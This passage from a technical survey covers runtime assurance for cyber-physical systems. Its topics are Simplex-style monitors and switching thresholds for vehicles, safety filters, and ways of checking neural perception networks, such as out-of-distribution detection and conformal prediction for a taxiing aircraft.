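In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) use software to search for proofs of recoverability. They divide the vehicle's states into four levels of risk. Checks must be frequent enough that the vehicle can't enter and leave the worst level between them, or skip the level at which the monitor switches. The recovery function must then return the vehicle to the lowest level within a fixed number of cycles, without entering the worst one. They prove that under these conditions it is enough to check a single recovery.

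Their tool proved that, with checks every tenth of a second, the vehicle recovers within five cycles in one version of a pedestrian-crossing scenario, and it found a counterexample to recovery within four. When the vehicle followed a car that might brake at 5 or 8 metres per second squared, the tool could not determine within an hour whether the interval was short enough.

### The threshold for the vehicle

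For the vehicle, the worst the network can do is make the speed controller accelerate as hard as possible until the brakes take hold. Let v be the speed, a the strongest acceleration, b the deceleration under full braking and e the most by which the monitor may overestimate the distance. The monitor must switch when the measured distance falls below

D = vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b) + e.

Suppose the road is damp, so that b is 6 metres per second squared instead of the 8 in earlier sections, and that Δ is 0.3 seconds, including the interval between checks. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 33.3 metres. Travelling for 0.3 seconds at constant speed adds 6 metres. If the vehicle instead accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for those 0.3 seconds, it covers only another 14 centimetres before braking starts, but it is then moving at 20.9 metres per second and needs 3.1 metres more to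 stop. This brings the threshold to 42.5 metres. If the radar can overestimate the distance by up to 2 metres, the threshold is 44.5 metres.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Threshold (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 35.4 | −9.1 |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 62.7 | +18.2 |
| Total delay of 0.5 s | 50.9 | +6.4 |
| No acceleration during the delay | 41.3 | −3.2 |
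| Speed of 25 m/s | 65.5 | +21.0 |
| True speed 0.5 m/s above the measured speed | 46.4 | +1.9 |

Braking strength is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because the vehicle can't measure the road's grip well until it brakes, and a better radar would help little. If the monitor's calculation uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared but the road allows only 4, the vehicle could still be moving at 12 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle.

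Without the range error, D is the safe distance from a stationary obstacle under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published rule for automated driving. Nigam and Talcott define their risk levels for following another car by setting the rule's reaction time to one, two or three check intervals. A vehicle in the lowest risk level can misjudge the risk twice in a row without breaking the rule. In the example, tolerating one wrong check adds a tenth of a second to Δ and about 3.2 metres to D.

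Margins like these can also interrupt a network that is working well. Suppose the speed controller brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and aims to stop just short of the obstacle. From 20 metres per second it starts braking 67 metres away, well outside the threshold. But parts of the margin do not shrink with speed, so when the vehicle has slowed to 8.5 metres per second, 12 metres from the obstacle, the monitor takes over even though the controller would have stopped in time. The easiest remedy is to leave the monitor as it is and have the controller aim to stop 3 metres further back, so that the vehicle never reaches the threshold.

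### Classic Simplex, and what happens when it switches late

In the classic Simplex architecture, the monitor checks each command before the system executes it. It predicts the state the command would lead to and passes the command on if that state is in R. Otherwise, it substitutes the recovery function's command. Because the monitor uses the actual command, it doesn't have to assume the worst possible one. If the command is only to coast, the threshold in the example falls to 41.3 metres, provided the prediction covers the whole delay.

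To check whether a state is in R, engineers can work out the set in advance, as with the formula for D, or have the monitor simulate the recovery function during operation until the system reaches a state known to be safe, such as standstill. Hobbs and colleagues explain that working out the set in advance needs little onboard computing but may be intractable for complex systems. Simulation during operation works better in a changing environment, but long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

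*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Whether the fallback controller can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends. Before operation, the team divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated a recoverable set for each, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot might meet while recovering and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all of them. This set is at least as large as the set of states recoverable for every possible curvature, so the monitor can switch later. The decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

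The tests also show what happens when the switch comes too late. The team made the primary controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the design, predicting one cycle ahead always kept the robot within a metre, but it failed badly on the physical robot.

| Prediction ahead | Largest deviation on the physical robot |
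|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor response time, so the real Δ was much longer than one cycle. Predicting further ahead makes up for this, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by testing, so the proof no longer covers the physical robot. They suggest including slip and motor response time in the design-time analysis instead. With a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the monitor supervised a neural network that had learned to steer from human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, with about one brief intervention per run.

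The robot had two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from more states and a fast one that returned to the path sooner. Having both let the primary controller stray slightly further before the monitor stepped in. But when the monitor predicted 0.5 seconds ahead, the only violations came from runs that used both fallbacks, apparently when the monitor switched straight to the faster one. A second fallback lets the system recover from more states, but designers must also make the additional switches safe.

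### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Classic Simplex needs a recovery function that engineers have verified for every state in R. Verification is easy for full braking but much harder for a fallback that steers through traffic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement and treats the recovery controller as untrusted. Its monitor checks each plan individually and allows only those that pass.

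A plan is a finite list of commands, the last of which the system repeats indefinitely. It is permanently safe if the system stays in S throughout, whatever the disturbances. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The primary component proposes a command.
2. The recovery controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan or, if there is uncertainty, calculates all the states that the system might reach. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is not, or if the calculation takes too long, the monitor keeps the stored one.
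4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

The vehicle's plan might be to apply light throttle for a tenth of a second, then steer onto the hard shoulder and brake to a stop. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle continues with this one, which already passed, and starts to pull over.

The safety proof is again an induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After it executes the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. So the system always has a permanently safe plan, however bad the two controllers are. Synergistic Simplex, described earlier, also checks new plans before accepting them, but it falls back on full braking rather than a stored plan.

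A monitor that rejected every plan would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the primary component keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some way to stay safe permanently, the recovery controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real controllers will fall short of these conditions, which will cause more interventions.

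The first experiment simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Both controllers chose their commands by numerical optimization, which doesn't guarantee avoiding collisions. At the eleventh step of a run with seven robots, the recovery controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. In a stress test with 12 robots, the monitor switched to a stored plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. When the team added uncertainty about the positions or motion of seven robots, calculating the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds.

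In the second experiment, the primary controller steered F-16 aircraft straight across a circle from all sides, so they would have collided in the middle. The recovery controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handle one intruder at a time, so the team adapted them to larger groups. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

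| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the monitor | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft far from their routes. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together and changed their paths less. With 15 aircraft, the traffic formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

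The half-foot of spare room in the last case depends on an exact model with no wind or measurement error. Real aircraft would need a larger margin. Computing time may also be a problem. The software simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second decision period. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, and a plan that permanently separates 15 aircraft may well be longer than seven seconds. Unless the monitor had several processors, it could run late and leave the aircraft following old plans, though this would not make the system unsafe.

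### Giving control back

A monitor that returns control as soon as the state is back in T can make the ride very uncomfortable. Suppose the vehicle reaches the threshold of 44.5 metres at 20 metres per second. If the brakes acted instantly, a tenth of a second of full braking would put it back inside T by about 0.3 metres, and the monitor would release them. If the network then accelerates for a tenth of a second, it uses up 3 metres of margin, which takes another second of braking to regain. The brakes would release and engage again about once a second. This is still safe, by the induction above, but it wears out the brakes.

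The original Simplex systems avoided the problem by leaving the primary component off until someone re-enabled it. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor latched if it keeps the recovery function in control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues study two conditions for returning control to a neural network. The monitor can simulate the network for some time ahead and return control if it would not have to switch again in that time. Or it can wait until the state is well inside the switching boundary. They used the second condition for a small simulated rover. With the rover at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the monitor switches to braking when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41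 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances guarantees at least four more steps before another switch.

Returning control to the network makes more sense if the network has learned something in the meantime. In Neural Simplex, the network continues to propose commands while the recovery function is in control. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and the network trains on the results, with a large penalty for any command that would have taken the system out of R.

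The team first trained the rover's network for five million steps in a field of 12 obstacles, then ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor switched to the recovery function in 456 of these runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates while that function was in control. To measure the effect, the team tested the network without the recovery function from 1,000 starting points and ended a run whenever the network produced an unrecoverable command.

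| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for three million more steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations where the network had failed. But the obstacles were always in the same places, so the table provides little evidence about performance in new surroundings. The recovery function also held control for about 16 seconds per affected run, which is a long time for a system that is meant to reach a destination.

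The other main experiment concerned an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The team deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor switched in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In every one of 1,000 test runs, the original network eventually proposed an unrecoverable dose, while the retrained one never did.

What a network trains on seems to greatly affect how often it proposes unrecoverable commands. In a pendulum-balancing test, Phan and colleagues compared their penalty with the common practice of replacing each unrecoverable command and training on the replacement. Networks trained on replacements proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with the penalty did so in none. A network that never experiences the consequences of its bad commands may learn to depend on the monitor. The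 safety proof would still hold, but the monitor could have to intervene constantly.

### Altering a command

A switch can only apply the network's command or full braking. Safety filters, introduced earlier as a defence against faulty sensors, can also apply any command in between. Their safety condition often comes from a control barrier function, which is positive inside the set the system must stay in and zero on the set's boundary.

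For the vehicle, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after a full stop, m = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle. The distance alone would not work, because its rate of change depends on the speed and not on the current command. If the vehicle accelerates at rate u, with u negative for braking, m changes at the rate −v − vu/b. The filter lets m shrink, but no faster than km for some constant k. Solving for u gives

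u ≤ b(km/v − 1).

If v = 20, b = 6 and k = 1 per second, and we ignore delays for now, the filter lets the controller accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the obstacle is 63 metres away. The filter allows no acceleration at 53 metres, requires half braking at 43 metres, and requires full braking at 33 metres, where m is zero. Full braking always satisfies the condition while m is at least zero, so there is always a permitted command. With k = 2, the filter would first intervene at 48 metres and then tighten the limit more quickly.

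In a real vehicle, m must also include the delay and range error from the earlier threshold, or the filter will act too late, as a switch would without them. The filter is "minimal" only in the sense that it makes the smallest change to each command that its condition allows. The designer chooses that condition, and here a cautious k restricts the vehicle much earlier than a switch would.

Hobbs and colleagues regard smooth intervention as a main advantage of filters, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering, the rapid alternation between commands, among their drawbacks. Judging by the formula, both can be right, depending on the speed. At 20 metres per second, a 2-metre jump in the measured distance changes the permitted acceleration by only 0.6 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the same jump changes it by 6 metres per second squared, enough to go from coasting to full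 braking.

Filters also require more of the trusted software, which has to solve an optimization problem in every cycle when there are several constraints. The problem is usually well-behaved for systems whose motion depends linearly on the command. For others, Jäger and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee an answer in time, and Mehmood and colleagues point out that the problem may have no solution at some step. In either case, the system can fall back on a stored plan.

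Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, also object that filters hold a system back from its limits, where racing cars and agile robots perform best and where models are least accurate. Their alternative leaves the primary controller's commands unchanged until a single switch to a recovery controller. Engineers calculate a tube around a reference path that the recovery controller follows. If the switch happens anywhere inside the tube, the distance to the path, measured in a suitable way, shrinks to at most e^(−γt) of its starting value after t seconds. With γ = 1 per second, less than 5% of the distance remains after three seconds. The monitor compares this distance with the tube's radius, so the model needs to be accurate only for the recovery controller.

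The team used the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from a line at the limits of its grip. However, the guarantee holds only if the car is still inside the tube when the switch happens. The monitor schedules the switch by predicting what both controllers will do, and a learned controller may not behave as predicted. The worst-case rule does not need such a prediction, but it switches earlier.

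### When stopping is dangerous

In the examples so far, the vehicle is safe once it stops. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so in the F-16 experiment the initial stored plan had every aircraft fly in circles that never meet. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same idea for spacecraft, which can coast on orbits that keep a safe distance from one another. The proof requires a set of states that the system can remain in indefinitely, and standstill is the simplest example.

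The artificial pancreas has a weaker fallback. Its recovery function can only turn off the insulin pump, which does nothing about insulin already in the body. The recoverable set must therefore exclude every state in which the last dose will still push blood sugar too low, and the monitor must act long before the danger shows up in a reading.

Stopping the vehicle becomes dangerous when someone is close behind. Suppose a car follows 15 metres back at the same 20 metres per second, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and it can also brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 63 metres to stop, so the vehicle in front must take at least 48 metres to stop to avoid being hit, which limits its braking to about 4.1 metres per second squared. With this gentler fallback, the threshold for the obstacle ahead rises from 44.5 to about 61 metres.

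If the obstacle first appears at 50 metres, the vehicle can't satisfy both constraints by braking. The safe set has to include the gap behind, and the vehicle must either drive more slowly, keep an escape lane free or accept one of the two risks. A monitor that looks only ahead would trigger full braking without comparing those risks.

Several fallbacks can help, but they may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. A monitor that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost considerably more to develop.

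The requirements for the F-16's ground-collision system put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete it. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers had the system start its pull-up no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so that it acts only after an alert pilot would have. Designers of road vehicles could run a similar study to find out how much of their safety margin drivers will notice.

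### Checking that the mission is still possible

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor's check from collisions to the mission, since a vehicle can avoid every obstacle and still fail to reach its goal. The vehicle must pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted zones and reach its goal within a fuel budget. Before the vehicle executes a high-level command, the monitor simulates its effects several steps ahead and rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission.

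The main test used a simple highway simulator and a planner built to skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste fuel. In 108 runs per method, the planner alone completed 44% of its missions. A conventional Simplex monitor also got 44%, because it never detected a mission fault. The new monitor reached 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted zone from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test where a neural network issued the commands, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

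Looking further ahead helped up to a point. About half the missions succeeded with one or two steps of lookahead, 72% with four, and 73% with eight. When there were no faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, but these rates seem to come from about six runs per setting and don't follow a clear pattern.

In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback took over but did not prevent the failure, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane. The monitor checks where the planner's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could still succeed from there. In terms of the switching rule, it checks a version of S over a few steps and never checks R.

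To guarantee that a mission is completed, as well as that it is safe, the designer would need a fallback that can finish the mission and a set of states from which it has enough fuel and time to do so. For a delivery vehicle, the fallback might be a fixed route to the nearest charging station. The monitor would then reject any detour that would leave too little charge to get there. This keeps the vehicle from being stranded, although the parcel may still arrive late.

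## Checking a perception network when the true state is not measured

The switching threshold in the previous section included e, the largest amount by which the monitor may overestimate the distance to the obstacle. Engineers can measure e for a radar, but nobody knows it for the camera network, because the error may be small for thousands of images and 50 metres for the next one. A second, trusted measurement of the distance would reveal the error, but a vehicle that had one would have little need for the network's estimate.

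Several research groups have studied the same example of this problem, an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A simple controller steers to bring both to zero. If the network estimates a cross-track error of zero when the aircraft is 5 metres left of the centreline, the controller won't correct the offset, and the aircraft may roll off the edge of the runway.

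### Comparison with other sensors and with motion

The Collins Aerospace demonstration estimated the cross-track error in three ways besides the neural network. As Cofer describes it, the preferred monitor adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time. A second finds the painted centreline in the image by conventional edge and pattern detection, and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. A third adds up inertial measurements of acceleration and is used when neither of the others is available. A selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence.

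The monitors have to work together because position estimates made by summing measurements drift. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second in the sideways velocity produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the acceleration produces only half a metre after ten seconds, but 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS position whenever it has a good view of the line. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two and bridges short gaps.

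The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which can leave the aircraft at normal speed, slow it or halt it. The manager checks both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked, so a wrong estimate that leaves the aircraft near the centreline causes no intervention. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. In one demonstration, a network trained only on afternoon images was run at noon, and the manager slowed or halted the aircraft because of its predicted position. Cofer gives no rates of missed or false alarms, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

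Glare or a dirty lens can mislead both the network and a vision monitor that uses the same camera, and snow can hide the line from any camera. These checks also depend on the runway being fixed. GPS can locate an aircraft relative to a surveyed centreline, but a survey can't show a car that has just broken down. Comparing the network's estimates with the vehicle's motion catches only sudden changes in the error, so the vehicle's monitor needs a sensor that detects the obstacle itself, as in Perception Simplex.

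### Rules about the network's output

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by the NASA researchers He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor built for a similar taxiing network in the flight simulator X-Plane. The monitor uses R2U2, the tool from the section on properties, to check rules written in temporal logic. One rule raises an alarm when the heading error stays above 10° for about ten seconds. Others allow implausible outputs that last less than two seconds, but no more than three of them in 20 seconds. The monitor can also add up the errors to look for a bias and analyse their frequencies to look for oscillation.

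Most of these rules use the network's own estimates, so the heading alarm works if the network detects that the aircraft is pointing the wrong way and the controller fails to correct it. A network that always reports 0° would never trigger the alarm. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic study would add signals such as GPS and runway maps.

The way they chose the limits may be the more useful part of their work. Their tool SYSAI runs the simulator, fits a statistical model to the results and picks the next runs close to the boundary between success and failure, where new data improves the model most. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, and counted a run as successful if the cross-track error stayed below a limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Aircraft that started to the left of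 the centreline did much better than those that started to the right, which suggests a gap in the training data or a problem with the camera's position.

Those runs all took place at 9 a.m. When the team varied the time of day and kept the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training set, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images. This time window is easy to turn into a rule because the onboard clock was one of the monitor's signals and does not depend on the network.

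*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a later paper by He and Schumann, adds a second network. One network has a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other does better there but makes large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor activates whichever network the SYSAI analysis found to be better in the current situation, and switches to a trusted fallback if neither is good enough. To choose by position, the monitor needs a rough estimate of where the aircraft is. A network whose estimate is wrong can't supply this, so it helps that the monitor also receives signals from the navigation system.

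### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can also check whether the image resembles the network's training images. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and it doesn't require the true position. A common tool is the autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on images of clear mornings rebuilds a snowy runway badly, and the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as a score for how unusual the image is.

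An unusual image is not always dangerous. In one study, He and colleagues put a black square on the camera image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In many parts of the image, the square did not affect taxiing. It created a high risk of failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel, where the network probably detects the centreline. A detector that reacted to every spot would stop the aircraft for harmless ones. The team's monitor finds the spot by conventional image processing, compares it with a map of the sensitive regions, and raises an alarm only if the risk is high enough and lasts. The map is specific to one trained network, so engineers would have to redraw it after retraining.

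A network can also be wrong on familiar inputs. The traffic-sign classifier from the first section was wrong on 4% of German signs, even though it was trained on German signs. A detector of unusual inputs is not designed to flag such errors.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone measured how well such a detector can protect a taxiing aircraft in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). Their network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. In 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately degraded, and the aircraft left the runway every time. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires the aircraft's speed but not the camera.

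The team defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7°. They recorded 100 runs in varied weather and noted the autoencoder's score at the first fault in each run that had one. They then set the alarm threshold low enough that only a chosen fraction of these faults scored below it. In 900 new runs, the share of missed faults stayed within this guaranteed limit for every fraction they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even for a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

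The guarantee on missed alarms holds even if the score is useless, but the monitor would then raise an alarm almost all the time. A better score reduces false alarms. The guarantee requires at least 20 recorded faults to limit missed alarms to 5%, and at least 100 to limit them to 1%. Recording 100 perception faults is cheap in a simulator but could be expensive with a real aircraft.

More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would have failed without the intervention. The rest would have stayed on the runway, some presumably because the estimate recovered or the error happened to push the aircraft the right way. Stopped aircraft had to remain stopped, because the method doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm.

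The Collins Aerospace design used a confidence monitor to check whether the input image was representative of the training data. If it was, the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. This makes the monitor's signal a waiver, like the lane link in Synergistic Simplex, unless the position monitors must also agree before the aircraft recovers.

### What access to the network's insides adds

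Another type of monitor that Cofer lists tracks the network's internal activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an image. Engineers record which activation patterns occur on the training images and which accompany large errors. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern that is unfamiliar or linked to large errors. Cofer reports no results for this type.

In principle, such a monitor can detect errors that a check of the output can't. A sharp image of a car at 80 metres and a blurred image of a car at 30 may both lead to the answer "80 metres", yet produce different activations. The inequality on indistinguishable states implies that an external monitor that reads only the answer can't tell the correct estimate from the wrong one.

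The network calculates its activations from the image, so they can't contain anything that the image lacks. If a dark obstacle at night leaves no trace in the pixels, it leaves none in the activations either. The activations may also contain less than the image. A network that has never learned to recognise fallen trees may discard the features that would reveal one, and a monitor that reads only the later layers would then miss the tree too. With access to the activations, the monitor mostly avoids having to extract features itself, whereas a radar adds new evidence. Engineers also have to recalibrate the monitor after the network is retrained, because its activations will be different.

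A related method uses a general-purpose vision network, which need not be the network under supervision, to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an engineer describes a condition such as "the gripper is holding the block" with a few reference images. The condition counts as true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image, and temporal logic combines such conditions over time.

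On three simulated robot-arm tasks, this monitor achieved an average F1 score of 0.817. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events detected, and 1 is perfect.) Two detectors that only measured how unusual an embedding was scored 0.790 and 0.751, and one of them did better than the new monitor on one task, so telling the monitor what to look for helped only a little. On recordings of real robots, the monitor identified the right order of events in four of five episodes. It failed in one where different stages of the task had similar embeddings, which are hard to separate whatever logic the monitor applies to them.

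### From one estimate to a set of possible states

The checks so far test whether to trust the network's answer. Another approach keeps the answer but widens it from a single estimate to a set of states that probably includes the true one. Conformal prediction is a way to choose how large this set must be. It treats the network as a black box and uses a calibration set of images that were not used in training and whose true states are known.

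Suppose the network sorts each taxiing image into one of five positions, from far left to far right, and gives each position a probability. An engineer scores each of 19 calibration images as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true position, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The engineer wants the set to include the true position 90% of the time, so uses the 18th smallest score as the threshold. If that threshold is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every position with a probability of at least 0.15, because those positions have scores of at most 0.85.

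| Position | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| In the set? | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The monitor concludes that the aircraft is on the left or in the centre.

Ranking the scores shows why the engineer uses the 18th. If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its unobservable score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 calibration scores. It has an 18/20 probability of being among the lowest 18, in which case the true position is in the set. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted error rate α, the engineer uses the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This argument holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

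The same procedure works for distances. If the score is the amount by which the network overestimates the distance, and the 18th smallest score is 12 metres, then a reported 62 metres means the true distance is at least 50 metres, with 90% coverage. This gives the designer a value for e that holds only most of the time.

### Actions that are safe for every state in the set

A shield is a filter that removes unsafe actions from a controller's choices. Suppose the following actions are safe in each position.

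| Position | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| Far left | right |
| Left | straight, right |
| Centre | left, straight, right |
| Right | left, straight |
| Far right | left |

For the set "left or centre", the shield permits only straight and right, the actions on both lists. For "left or right", it permits only straight. For "far left or right", the lists share no actions, so the shield permits none. In a runtime assurance architecture, the monitor would then switch to the recovery function.

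In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built such a shield for a small wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft on a simulated taxiway. They divided the robot's situation into 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. An action counts as safe in a state if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next five steps stays below a limit, assuming the best possible steering after that action. The team tried limits of 10, 20 and 30%. Calculating this probability requires a model of how the robot moves, but not of how a taxiway looks to a camera.

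They collected 5,500 images, used 825 of them for calibration, and built sets with 95, 99 and 99.5% coverage. They then counted how often the network produced each set in each true state, and calculated the probability of failing, getting stuck or succeeding in runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they calculated the same probabilities for a shield that uses only the network's single best estimate.

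The sets generally reduced the probability of failure, and higher coverage reduced it further. But higher coverage also makes the sets larger, and larger sets more often left the robot stuck, with no permitted action. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 99% or more, it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs, so part of the drop in failures at high coverage is due to runs that ended early. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop and take another picture.

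The calculation also draws a new set at every step, and the draw depends only on the robot's true state. A real network in afternoon light may make the same mistake in image after image. Persistent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because the robot gets no correct estimate in between. The calculated probabilities of failure could therefore well be too low.

### What the coverage promise assumes

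The argument about ranks works only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If an engineer calibrates on morning images and the aircraft taxis at 3 p.m., the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones. The set may then miss the true state far more often than the guarantee allows, and the procedure does not detect this. Sinha and colleagues account for the effect by adding the total-variation distance between the fault distributions in calibration and in operation to their bound on the rate of missed alarms. If that distance is 0.2, a bound of 10% becomes 30%.

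The shield can break the assumption. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images from random places on the taxiway, but a shielded robot doesn't visit places at random. They suggest running the shielded robot, recalibrating on new images from its runs, and repeating, but they leave it to future work to show that this leads to the safety guarantee they want. For a robot that always knows its state, they prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ and the robot never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, this bound is 96%, which is too high to be much of a guarantee.

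Coverage of 99% also applies only to a single image, and a 1% risk per decision is far too high at ten decisions a second. Successive images are far from independent, so the misses may come in clusters. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each run as a single data point. They calibrate on the first fault of each run, so their guarantee covers the whole run.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* lets us compare the two kinds of guarantee. Its monitors take images as input and certify conditions such as "there has been enough room ahead during the last 16 steps". An engineer can combine these conditions in new ways without retraining the monitors. One design estimates seven current quantities, such as the clearance in front, and stores them. The other directly estimates how well each of 70 basic conditions has held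 over a period. Both subtract a conformal margin from their estimate and certify the condition only if the result is positive.

The researchers tested them on a simulated crossroads with pedestrians and on traffic that Waymo recorded. The table gives the margins for the clearance in front, with 90% coverage at a random moment. A smaller margin lets the monitor certify more.

| Period covered | Crossroads, stored estimates | Crossroads, direct estimate | Waymo, stored estimates | Waymo, direct estimate |
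|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Last 4 steps | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Last 16 steps | 2.25 | 0.56 | 2.94 | 1.91 |

The stored estimates need a large margin over long periods because the margin must cover the worst of many errors. Predicting the result for the whole period is harder for the network but leaves only one error to cover.

For the 16-step condition on the Waymo data, requiring the guarantee to hold at every moment of a drive raised the direct monitor's margin from 1.91 to 8.78 and cut the share of moments it could certify from 86% to 41%. The share for the monitor with stored estimates fell only from 74% to 66%.

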